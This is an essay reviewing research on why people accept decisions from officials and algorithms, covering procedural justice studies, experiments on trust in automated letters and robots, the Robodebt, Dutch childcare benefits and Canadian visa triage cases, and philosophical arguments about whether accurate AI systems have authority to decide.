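In Pósch's experiments, people's sense of their own power, rather than their social identity, connected fair treatment with legitimacy, which does not fit Tyler's account. On this evidence, a claimant who gets to explain his two months' wages may think better of the office because he had some say in the matter rather than because he feels more like a full member of society. The surveys modestly support identity as the link, but only by assuming the order of events, so Pósch's experiments deserve more weight on this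 point. One of them tried to change the intermediate attitude directly instead of only measuring it. However, his participants were paid online volunteers, who may respond differently from people facing a real officer.

Pósch, Jackson and others also used the Scottish data to separate a willing sense of obligation from the feeling of having no choice. Bottoms and Tankebe had worried that surveys would confuse the two. The willing kind changed with how fairly the police behaved and was linked to cooperation and to obeying traffic laws, while the resigned kind hardly changed. A questionnaire that mixes them will therefore tend to understate the effect of fair treatment.

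### What people say when researchers ask why

Many recent experiments give people a short description of an encounter with the police, as Trinkner and colleagues did. Most compare very fair officers with very unfair ones. These experiments can show that the description changed people's attitudes, but perhaps for reasons the researchers didn't intend. Someone who reads about a rude officer at a traffic stop may imagine a rougher neighbourhood or a worse driver, and this imagined scene, rather than the officer's rudeness, may affect the answer.

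In *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance*, Nivette and van der Vegt (2025) had a representative sample of 2,003 American adults each read one of several versions of a traffic stop. To check whether the officer's behaviour alone caused any differences in responses, they asked about features of the scene that this behaviour should not have changed and had participants explain their answers in their own words. Better treatment made the police seem more legitimate, but it did not make people more likely to say they would comply. The additional questions and written answers raised doubts about whether the officer's behaviour alone caused the effect on legitimacy.

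The lack of an effect on compliance is not very surprising for a traffic stop. Most drivers will hand over their licence even to an officer they consider rude, since refusing is risky and achieves nothing. The study is therefore weak evidence about rules that people can break unnoticed, such as the one on reporting earnings. Legitimacy ought to matter most for rules of that kind.

A Dutch version, *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (January 2026), again found that fairer treatment was related to how legitimate the police seemed in that encounter, but the checks showed that the description also affected answers in other ways. When respondents explained why they would trust the officer and comply, they often referred to what society generally expects of people, not necessarily to anything the officer had done.

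These explanations have limits, because people don't always know why they do things. A general norm of obeying the police could also depend on decades of reasonably fair policing, which a story about a single encounter can't test. But the answers suggest that much everyday compliance is a habit people bring to an encounter. A claimant who reports his earnings on time may never have considered whether the office has the right to ask. If so, he might keep reporting even after one rude letter, and politeness in a single letter might do little to persuade a neighbour who has never reported anything.

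## Why people accept or refuse decisions made by algorithms

Most research on fair treatment and legitimacy concerns people dealing with other people, such as a driver and the officer who stops her. A claimant who learns by letter that a computer decided his case has had no such encounter. He may judge the decision much as he would judge a caseworker's, or he may object to a computer deciding at all.

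In an early study, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine online surveys in the United States, each with roughly 380 to 540 people. Participants read 20 to 30 short descriptions of decisions by companies, such as whom to hire or which songs to suggest. They used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how much they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

The average rating was much higher when the person in the description got a good result (33) than when they got a bad one (−4). A right to appeal raised the rating for bad results to 18 but hardly changed the rating for good ones. Assessing the system's impact beforehand, or hiring a professional to oversee it, did no better than just telling people that a computer had decided. When the program had partly used the person's race, the rating fell to −34 even for good results, and a right to appeal raised it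 by only about ten points.

Procedure mattered to these participants, but less than the result and the reasons for it. However, they were judging how companies treated strangers, and someone who has just lost their own income may judge differently.

### Being heard, consistency, respect and motives

Tyler's four elements of procedural justice describe how officials behave, and each changes when software decides.

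An online form can easily ask a claimant to explain why two months' wages reached his bank account at once, but if the program calculates his payment from tax records alone, his explanation has no effect. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) studied how people respond to group decisions that go against them. How far participants felt heard varied greatly with how they could take part. Their willingness to abide by a decision depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and they could see how it was made. One participant admitted that the result mattered too: "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy".

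Software's clearest advantage is consistency, since two caseworkers may read the same file differently. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 people about an algorithm that helped employers choose interviewees or helped courts decide on bail. People of all political leanings approved of the algorithm when it was equally likely to recommend similar candidates from any group, and condemned it when it favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about favouring historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated this as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged.

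A claimant cannot tell from a single letter whether a system treats people consistently. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, suggest that people judge a system by their own idea of how it works, so a system that passes every statistical test of fairness may seem unfair to them. They have not yet tested this.

Respect is harder for an automated system to convey, because a computer produces courteous sentences without effort, and a reader who knows this has little reason to feel valued by them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites research on people's worry that automated evaluation cannot weigh their individual circumstances. It also cites a 2018 study whose title quotes the complaint that such decisions are "reducing a human being to a percentage".

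Making the effort to explain a decision may show some respect. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that any kind of explanation increased trust in recommendations from a police algorithm. They think people may be responding to the effort the authorities made to explain, whatever the explanation contained.

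When a benefits office uses a fraud score, claimants can only judge the office's motives, because the score has none. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a study in Thailand in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government. It also describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI did little to increase trust, and existing attitudes to the government and to AI predicted trust better. A benefits office that claimants consider hostile will probably not change their minds by publishing its principles for using AI.

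### What an explanation adds

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared two forms of openness: giving people access to an algorithm and explaining its decision. Participants read about either a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation increased trust more than access did, and some of the benefit extended to the human decision-maker, but the effects differed between the two cases. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in China in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*. Explanation again increased trust, and this time access did too. Openness had larger effects where officials had more discretion, as they do with suspected fraud.

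Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared a good explanation from a computer with a bad one from a person. Offices may well face this choice, and neither of the experiments above tested it. The 4,250 participants were chosen to match the German population by age, gender and education. They read official letters about an asylum seeker's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Each letter was either signed by an official or said that the decision was fully automated.

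The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, some gave Ms L no reason for refusing her child a place. Some said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and others stated the general rule for allocating places. The most specific letters added either that the centres she had chosen were full or that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

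Participants rated the fairness of each decision on a seven-point scale. Taking the signed letter with no reasons as zero, Henning and Langenbach's estimates come out as follows:

| Reasons in the letter | Official decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| Why this applicant was refused | +0.82 | +0.64 |
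| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |

When no reasons were given, people rated the computer's decision as clearly less fair than a person's. Giving reasons specific to the applicant cut the difference by about two thirds, and an automated letter with such reasons was rated well above a signed letter with none. These results favour an automated letter that explains the claimant's own calculation over a stock paragraph with a caseworker's signature, if the benefits office has to choose between them.

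The second row of the table shows that saying a decision follows the regulations raised the ratings of both kinds of letter, even though it gives the applicant no information. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found a similar effect. People who believed they could get an explanation of an algorithm felt that they understood it better, even though they hadn't read one, and this could lead them to rely on it without good reason. An office could therefore make its decisions seem fairer without helping anyone to spot a mistake.

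Explaining how a system works in general seems to achieve less than explaining a particular decision. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) asked representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems used in areas such as finance, health and public services. Adding a plain explanation to a neutral description made people only slightly more willing to let the system decide, and worries about privacy persisted. This is unsurprising, since a general explanation doesn't tell refused applicants why they were refused, which is likely what they would ask.

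### Accuracy, human involvement and appeal

People might want a human decision or an appeal only because they expect the computer to make mistakes. To test this, researchers have to vary the error rate and the procedure separately. Wang and colleagues did this with 1,919 American job seekers, who each made eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems differed at random in six features, including the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent).

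| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
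| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

These figures imply that people chose a system about 32 per cent of the time when AI decided alone, and about 59 per cent of the time when a human decided. They valued having a human decide about as much as saving 20 in every 100 qualified applicants from a wrongful rejection.

People valued the appeal about as much at an error rate of 30 per cent as at 10 per cent, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction. If people valued the appeal only for the mistakes it could correct, its value should have tripled with the number of mistakes, from about 8 points to about 23, given the average effect of 15.6 points. People did not value a human decision more at the higher error rate either, and if anything valued it slightly less.

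Wang and colleagues think people may value procedure partly for its own sake. This agrees with older research they cite, in which people saw a decision as fairer when they had a say, even if it was too late to change anything. Alternatively, job seekers may doubt that an employer with a bad system would run a good appeal. They may also have treated each "available" on the screen as a point in a system's favour without considering how useful that option would be. The options required no effort from them in the experiment, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail.

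This result can be reconciled with Martin and Waldman's finding that participants valued an appeal only when the outcome was bad. A high error rate is a risk that applicants face beforehand, while a bad outcome has already happened to somebody. A claimant may think little about appeals when he applies, whatever the system's error rate, and a great deal about them when the office refuses him.

### Why the findings on human involvement conflict

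Adding a person to an automated decision process does not always make the decision more acceptable. Human oversight did not increase perceived legitimacy in Martin and Waldman's surveys, and Wang and colleagues cite a study of loan decisions in which adding a human supervisor did not affect perceived fairness. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, the human made the final decision. People may reasonably see little value in a supervisor who might approve whatever the computer proposes.

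However, the human's role cannot explain a result from China. *Power in the Loop*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, examined the Health Code, which the government used during the pandemic to decide who had to quarantine. Respondents considered cases in which they were confident that they posed no risk, and were less likely to call the quarantine decision reasonable when officials had been involved than when a data model had decided alone. Ethnic minorities, women and people registered as rural residents were especially likely to prefer the model, while Communist Party members tended to prefer human involvement.

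The paper's explanation is that people who expect officials to discriminate see some protection in automation, while people with connections benefit from an official's discretion. Alternatively, respondents may have blamed officials more because a person could have noticed and corrected the obvious mistake. Either way, people seem to compare the computer with the officials they expect to meet, not with an ideal official. A claimant whom caseworkers have insulted for years, for example, might be relieved that a computer will handle his next claim.

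The type of decision explains only some of the disagreement between studies. In each of Martin and Waldman's surveys, people thought algorithms less legitimate for hiring and insurance than for advertisements and music. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier studies in which people preferred automated decisions for traffic control and university admissions. Yet their own participants thought automated university admissions less fair than human ones, unless the decision letter gave individual reasons. In the daycare case, participants thought automated decisions somewhat less fair even with such reasons.

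Attitudes can also shift over time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two surveys about AI decisions, from insurance prices to the release of prisoners, and found less acceptance in the second. Ratings from before the boom may therefore overstate the public's current willingness to accept such decisions.

### Opinions about imagined decisions

The main weakness of this research is that nearly all of it records opinions about imagined cases. Nobody who read Ms L's letter had lost a daycare place, and none of the job seekers received a rejection they could appeal. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues are a partial exception, because they report that explanations also affected trust-related behaviour.

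People's opinions of automated decisions may be a poor guide to what they do. In a study by Wang and colleagues, participants rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at an average of 2.85 on a five-point scale, and their intention to apply to employers that used it at 3.24. About 8 per cent doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply. Someone who needs a job may not feel able to avoid every employer that uses AI, and a benefits claimant can't take a claim to another office.

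Surveys of policing and other authorities found only a weak correlation between legitimacy and compliance, so a fairness rating half a point higher on a questionnaire may make very little difference to compliance. A letter that persuades people to accept decisions would reduce pointless appeals against correct ones, but it could also stop people from appealing against wrong ones, so fewer appeals are not necessarily an improvement. An office could measure these effects by sending claimants different versions of the letter at random, counting how many repaid or appealed, and checking whether a sample of the decisions were correct.

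### Following a machine's instructions

Experiments with robots more often measure what people do. In the best-known one, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly, for example by going into the wrong room and driving in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. Outside the room, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door participants had come in through. All 26 participants followed the robot's direction.

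Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had just failed, as people had done in simulations without a realistic emergency. Asking people what they would do in an imagined fire would therefore have been misleading here.

The reason people followed the robot is less clear. The researchers suggest that it became an authority figure under time pressure. But participants may have believed that it had information about the building, which would be reliance rather than obedience. Heading for a back exit was also reasonable, since there was smoke in the corridor they had come through. Participants' behavior in some smaller follow-up trials is harder to justify. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

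Other experiments come closer to testing obedience, because the robot gave orders that people had little reason to consider helpful. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people did boring work under either a human or a humanoid robot. SWPS University, where the experiment took place, reports that 63 per cent obeyed the robot and 75 per cent obeyed the human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot, so counting only who obeyed would understate the difference.

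Some of the same researchers had earlier run a version of Milgram's study, *Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), in which either a professor or a robot told people to give electric shocks to someone else. Science in Poland reports that two people in each group withdrew. With so few refusals, the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference between the groups. It does show that people will follow a harmful order from a robot, at least in a university laboratory, though they may have been obeying the university and treating the robot as its messenger.

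People do not always follow machines. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which participants given a tedious task protested more to a robot than to a human. It also reports conflicting results on whether giving a robot more authority makes people comply more. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, which found that employees comply more with unethical instructions from human supervisors than from AI ones.

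Making a machine more likeable may not make people more willing to follow its advice. In experiments at Georgia Tech, participants preferred a humanlike agent but listened more to a robotic one, possibly because they thought a machine would be more objective. In a game where players could cooperate or retaliate, people became less cooperative over time with the humanlike agent but not with the robotic one. A friendly name and a chatty tone could therefore make claimants less likely to follow an automated assistant's advice, even if they like it more.

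People may respond differently to a demand for money than to advice or a boring task. The virtual-reality paper cites research by Jois and Wagner in which people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot, and perhaps did not accept its authority to punish. The claimant might feel the same about a computer that orders him to repay three months' benefits. But he may pay anyway, because the office can send a bailiff, which the robots in these experiments could not do.

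## Three automated government systems and the disputes over them

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a calculation with no legal basis to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at no less than 1.763 billion Australian dollars, asserted against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. We can't tell from these figures how many people accepted its right to the money, because it could also deduct repayments from their benefits, keep their tax refunds and take money from their bank accounts.

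### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian benefits for people on low incomes depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, while employers report each worker's annual pay to the tax office. Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that data matching used to find roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year between the two sets of records. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, and could use legal powers to get payroll records from an employer. Their guidelines let them spread annual earnings evenly across the fortnights only after they had tried every other way of finding the actual figures.

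Robodebt made this last resort the normal method. The software sent people a letter about the discrepancy and asked them to confirm or correct the employer's figure online. If they didn't reply, or didn't enter their earnings fortnight by fortnight, it divided the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given. If the averaged income was higher than what the person had reported, the software treated the difference as undeclared earnings and worked out an overpayment. In many cases it added a 10 per cent "recovery fee".

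Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and recipients lose 50 cents for every dollar they earn above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the second half. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
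|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| What the software assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit the software would allow | not claimed | $50 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged overpayment comes to $5,850, or $6,435 with the fee. She reported her earnings truthfully and was entitled to all of the $6,500 she received in benefits.

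Something very similar happened to a woman Glenn calls Ms H. She left a job in November 2010 and claimed a benefit, but the tax data showed her working there until the following June. The software averaged her pay over the whole year and produced a debt of $5,874.53, which the department eventually cut to zero.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same simplified rules, someone who earns $400 every second fortnight should have their payment cut by $150 in each of those fortnights, or $75 a fortnight on average. Averaging treats them as earning $200 every fortnight and cuts the payment by only $50. Glenn found that averaging had helped some people and overstated the debts of others, and that the department had never modelled how often each happened.

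### Letters, appeals and legal advice

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The letters also didn't explain averaging. A casual security guard confirmed his annual income because the figure was correct, and the software then used it to raise a debt of $3,777.43. That debt also fell to zero once he gave more detail about when he earned the money.

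Others had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some never saw the letter because it went to an old address or an online account they no longer checked. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had been through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

People could ask the department to reassess a debt and then go to a tribunal. But many did not know they could get a reassessment, and a legal centre in Launceston told an Australian parliamentary committee that people needed "a particular set of words" to get one done properly. Tribunal members repeatedly set debts aside because averaged income could not prove that a debt existed. The department recalculated the debts in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level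 decisions, so people who appealed later could not easily find out that others had won.

The government received warnings before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and in February 2015 officials told the minister that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. Glenn investigated after an outcry in the press at the end of 2016. He criticised the letters and the service but concluded that the system's rules matched the legislation. Ministers cited his report to defend the scheme for more than two years.

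The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission. The investigators did not refer either official for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence. They found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to them.

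Two challenges in the Federal Court ended the scheme. While they were under way, in September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government announced in November that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and the court made a declaration to the same effect. In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts.

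Compensation has taken much longer. A first settlement in 2021 paid about $112 million. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, which supported a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to it. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement with another $475 million in compensation. Most people from whom the government took money it wasn't owed can choose a fixed $1,750 without proving a loss. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone can ask for an individual assessment instead, which may bring more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments should arrive by March 2027, while individually assessed ones will start in mid-2028.

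### Unlawful policy, faulty software and staff errors

Robodebt's averaging software mostly did what officials had designed it to do. In July 2015, before the online system existed, staff began working through 100,000 discrepancies by hand and averaged people's income in the same way. The policy would have been unlawful even without a computer, but automation made it practical to apply to almost everyone. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, records that the department went from about 20,000 interventions a year to between 10,000 and 20,000 a week.

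Glenn's conclusion that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" shows how a test of the software can miss an unlawful policy. The system's arithmetic was correct, but under the law the debts depended on what people had earned in each fortnight, and the system didn't have those figures. Glenn also rejected press reports of a 20 per cent error rate. He said this was the share of people who turned out to have no debt after they explained the discrepancy, and that it had been about the same under the old process. He was right about what the figure meant, but it covered only people who replied, so it could not show how many debts were wrong among people who never did.

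The software also had faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice if an employer's name was written in two different ways. Better testing would have caught many of these faults, but the system would still have raised unlawful debts.

Staff made mistakes too. Ms H had uploaded her employment contract and bank statements, but the officer who reassessed her case still decided that she had worked the full year. That could be automation bias, although the case notes don't show why the officer got it wrong. More time or better training might have helped her, but it would have done little for most people, because the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. One staff member told the public service union that the compliance team could have pointed out many of the problems if anyone had asked.

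Each problem has its own remedy. Addressing an unlawful policy requires legal advice that officials can't hide, and courts or tribunals whose rulings change the policy as well as the individual case. Faulty software needs testing and repair. Staff who accept the output uncritically need time, information and permission to disagree with it. Services Australia reports that the government has accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions.

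### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands all three problems occurred together, and the courts were slower to help. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance in advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents paid the rest. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications for the likelihood of error or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and an official reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being told why the model had scored them highly.

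The authority's treatment of the families it selected had more to do with policy than with software. If parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share of the costs, the authority reclaimed the entire allowance for the year. Suppose that childcare cost €10,000, of which the allowance covered 80 per cent, and a mother could prove payments of only €9,500. Under a proportionate rule she would repay €400, but the authority would demand all €8,000. It also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refused them a normal repayment plan.

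The authority also acted on suspicion of whole groups. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised it for stopping 232 families' allowances because it suspected the childminding agency they used. The authority did not need a risk model to do this, so removing the model would not have protected those families.

Parents could file an objection with the authority and then go to court, but they often could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 it changed its position and held that the law allowed a proportionate calculation. A parent who had appealed earlier on the same facts would probably have lost, even with a good lawyer.

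In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and later fined it €2.75 million. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020) that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to violating basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021, after promising victims at least €30,000 each. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised around 40,000 as victims, many of whom were still waiting for an assessment of their actual losses.

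Even a lawful and accurate risk model would have sent families into a system that took back a year's support over a few hundred euros, and a fairer repayment rule would not have stopped the authority from singling out foreigners for checks. The officials who reviewed the flagged files may have trusted the scores too much, but they saw no reasons for the scores and so had no good way to decide how much to trust them.

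### Canada's triage of visa applications

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. No inquiry has found a failure like those in Australia and the Netherlands. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares what the government has disclosed about the system with what applicants write about their visas on Reddit.

The software sorts applications into tiers by complexity and can decide that a straightforward applicant is eligible, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer checks whether each applicant is admissible, makes the final decision and can reopen the question of eligibility. The officers don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, which should make it harder for them to defer to it, though an officer who receives a file with eligibility undecided could presumably guess that the software did not approve it.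 The model is a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the application. Government reviewers suggested trying more complex methods, but the department kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

This information comes from an official impact assessment and a peer review, both public. The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation, and many of the documents it mentions, such as those on bias testing, are not public. It also gives little detail about which facts move an application from one tier to another. Outsiders can therefore learn that safeguards exist but often can't check how well they work.

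Applicants learn even less. One Reddit user described a friend who needed a visa for a stopover of about four hours and declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. The refusal letter stated that his finances were insufficient for the trip. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. Others compared bank balances, passports and waiting times to work out what officers wanted. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused once asked whether to apply again before the birth or wait until the next year. A delay of a few months was a serious harm to her, and an assessment that treats refusals as reversible can easily overlook such harm.

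None of this shows that the software did anything wrong. Officers make all the refusals, so a complaint about a vague refusal letter is a complaint about the officer's reasons, and the letter might have been just as vague without triage. Das and colleagues also argue that faster processing mostly benefits people with simple applications. That is plausible given the design, but they had no waiting times for each tier. Their evidence from applicants is also thin. They collected 3,227 posts, of which only about 5 per cent dealt specifically with visitor visas, and they do not claim the posters represent applicants in general.

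A refused applicant can apply again or ask the Federal Court to review the decision, but doing either is difficult without knowing what was wrong with the first application. Regardless of the algorithm's merits, the study makes a good case for more specific refusal letters.

### Whether trust in government changed

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission, states that Robodebt made people less willing to engage with government services and trust them. This is plausible, but no published study seems to have measured people's trust before and after they received these debts, or compared them with similar people who received none.

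The recorded behaviour is hard to interpret. In a 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of people contacted the department after its first letter. The pilot came before the scandal, so the others' silence can't have been a reaction to it. Complaints and enquiries to the Ombudsman about Centrelink rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. The rise suggests growing dissatisfaction, but the people making them were still willing to take their problem to another public body.

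About 125,000 people had registered for the second settlement when the court approved it, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That is less than a third of the 433,000 who had unlawful debts. Some of the rest may have wanted nothing more to do with the government, moved house, or decided that the money wasn't worth the paperwork. People had to register with a law firm rather than the department that had pursued them.

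Australia's records might allow a better test. The department sent its letters in batches and paused the online system in January 2017. Researchers could compare people who received a letter just before the pause with similar people who had not yet been sent one, and see which group later claimed fewer of the benefits they qualified for. This would directly measure willingness to deal with the government, but it would miss any loss of trust among people who only read about the scheme.

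National surveys in the Netherlands show trust in parliament falling after 2020. But trust had been unusually high that year, early in the pandemic, and much else happened afterwards, so the surveys can't isolate the effect of the scandal. No survey seems to have followed the affected parents from before the accusations.

Canada has no comparable measurement of applicants' trust before and after the triage system. The Reddit users whom Das and colleagues studied mostly asked how to improve their next application and seldom disputed the department's right to refuse them. Anyone who still wants to visit Canada has to apply to the same department, so reapplying is weak evidence of trust.

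## Whether good performance gives an AI system the right to decide

Robodebt was unlawful and often wrong, so the government clearly had no right to the money it demanded. A system that works well is a harder case. Suppose the benefits office buys software that decides 99 in 100 claims correctly, while its caseworkers get 94 right. The software's higher accuracy is a good reason to use it, but it is less clear that this gives the office, or the company that built the software, any right to decide claims with it.

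Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that performance is not authorisation. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, reaches much the same conclusion. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI systems already exercise power over what people can know, have and do.
2. People who hold power over others owe them a justification for holding it.
3. Accuracy and safety show that someone uses power well, but not that they are entitled to it.

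If all three are true, a company or government cannot earn the right to decide just by building a system that decides well.

Abiri's claim differs from Lazar's in that it concerns perceived rather than normative legitimacy. Abiri's main example is social media, which gave far more people a chance to publish and organise but left many of them asking why a few firms should make the rules. If everyone came to accept accurate software because it was accurate, Abiri would have little to object to, but Lazar's objection would stand.

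### Whether a ranking or recommendation governs anyone

Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for computer systems that people use to exercise power by largely determining what others may know, have or do. For him, someone has power if they can change another person's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. By that standard, an agency that uses software to allocate visas has power, and so does a company whose search engine influences where millions of people learn how to vote.

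Tiny effects on individuals can add up. Suppose 10 million voters are evenly split between two parties, and a social media feed makes each of them 0.2 percentage points more likely to vote for the first party. No voter would notice, but the first party could expect to win by about 40,000 votes.

Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. By this definition, swinging an election is an exercise of power but not governing. A filter that blocks pirated films governs because it enforces copyright, while a targeted advert is only meant to sell something. A feed governs when it pushes down abusive posts, because this enforces a rule about how users may treat one another, but it hardly governs anyone when it suggests what to watch next. The fraud score does little governing while caseworkers use it only to choose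 which files to read first, but it becomes part of how the office governs once a score above 80 stops someone's payments.

Software can also govern without telling anyone what to do. In its virtual world, Meta put a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar so that nobody could get close enough to harass it. Lazar imagines a society, Pre-Emptopolis, that works entirely this way. Nobody there has to obey the law, because nobody is able to break it, but people could still ask what gave the designers the right to decide what is possible. Similarly, if an online benefits form rejects any claim without an employer's tax number, a claimant whose employer paid him in cash can't break the rule and defend himself afterwards.

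It is not always clear whose power this is. If software only follows instructions, the people behind it hold the power. Lazar thinks an AI system may hold some itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning and nobody effectively controls it. His example is Anthropic's chatbot Claude, whose first "constitution" drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its principles overlapped, conflicted and were not ranked, so the model did much of the interpreting. Lazar concludes that chatbots govern their users, within limits. That seems right when a chatbot refuses a request, though he points out that governing users does not make the chatbot morally responsible.

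### Whether the freedom to leave replaces consent

Lazar thinks power over others needs justification even if nobody abuses it. People under it are at risk of wrongful interference, they are not the equals of whoever holds it, and they don't get to shape the rules they live by. He therefore asks what power is for, how its holder uses it, and who has the right to hold it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, show why good results do not settle who may decide. Someone may manage her friend's money much better than he does, and care about him too, but that does not entitle her to take over his finances.

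Technology companies can reply that users agreed to their terms and are free to leave. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that informed, voluntary consent can justify power, at least where little is at stake. That may be enough for a music app, but not for the claimant, who can't take his claim elsewhere. Consent is also the weakest justification for power over poorer people, who can least afford alternatives such as a distant school that doesn't use an admissions algorithm.

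Lazar adds objections that apply even when people can leave. If most users share their data, a company can infer a good deal about the few who refuse, so refusing gains them little. People who leave also need an acceptable alternative. If two platforms both treat people badly, choosing one of them does not give its owners a right to govern. If a well-run rival does exist, the owners of the bad platform would be basing their claim to authority on the rival's good behaviour.

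Lazar also objects that "take it or leave it" is not how equals settle the rules they share. This objection would be too broad if it applied to every business, since a restaurant can reasonably set its menu without giving customers a say. Lazar accepts that standards can be looser when the stakes are low, so the objection depends on how much of people's lives a service governs and how easily they could do without it. A trader who sells everything through one online marketplace could not easily do without it, so their position is closer to the claimant's than to a restaurant customer's.

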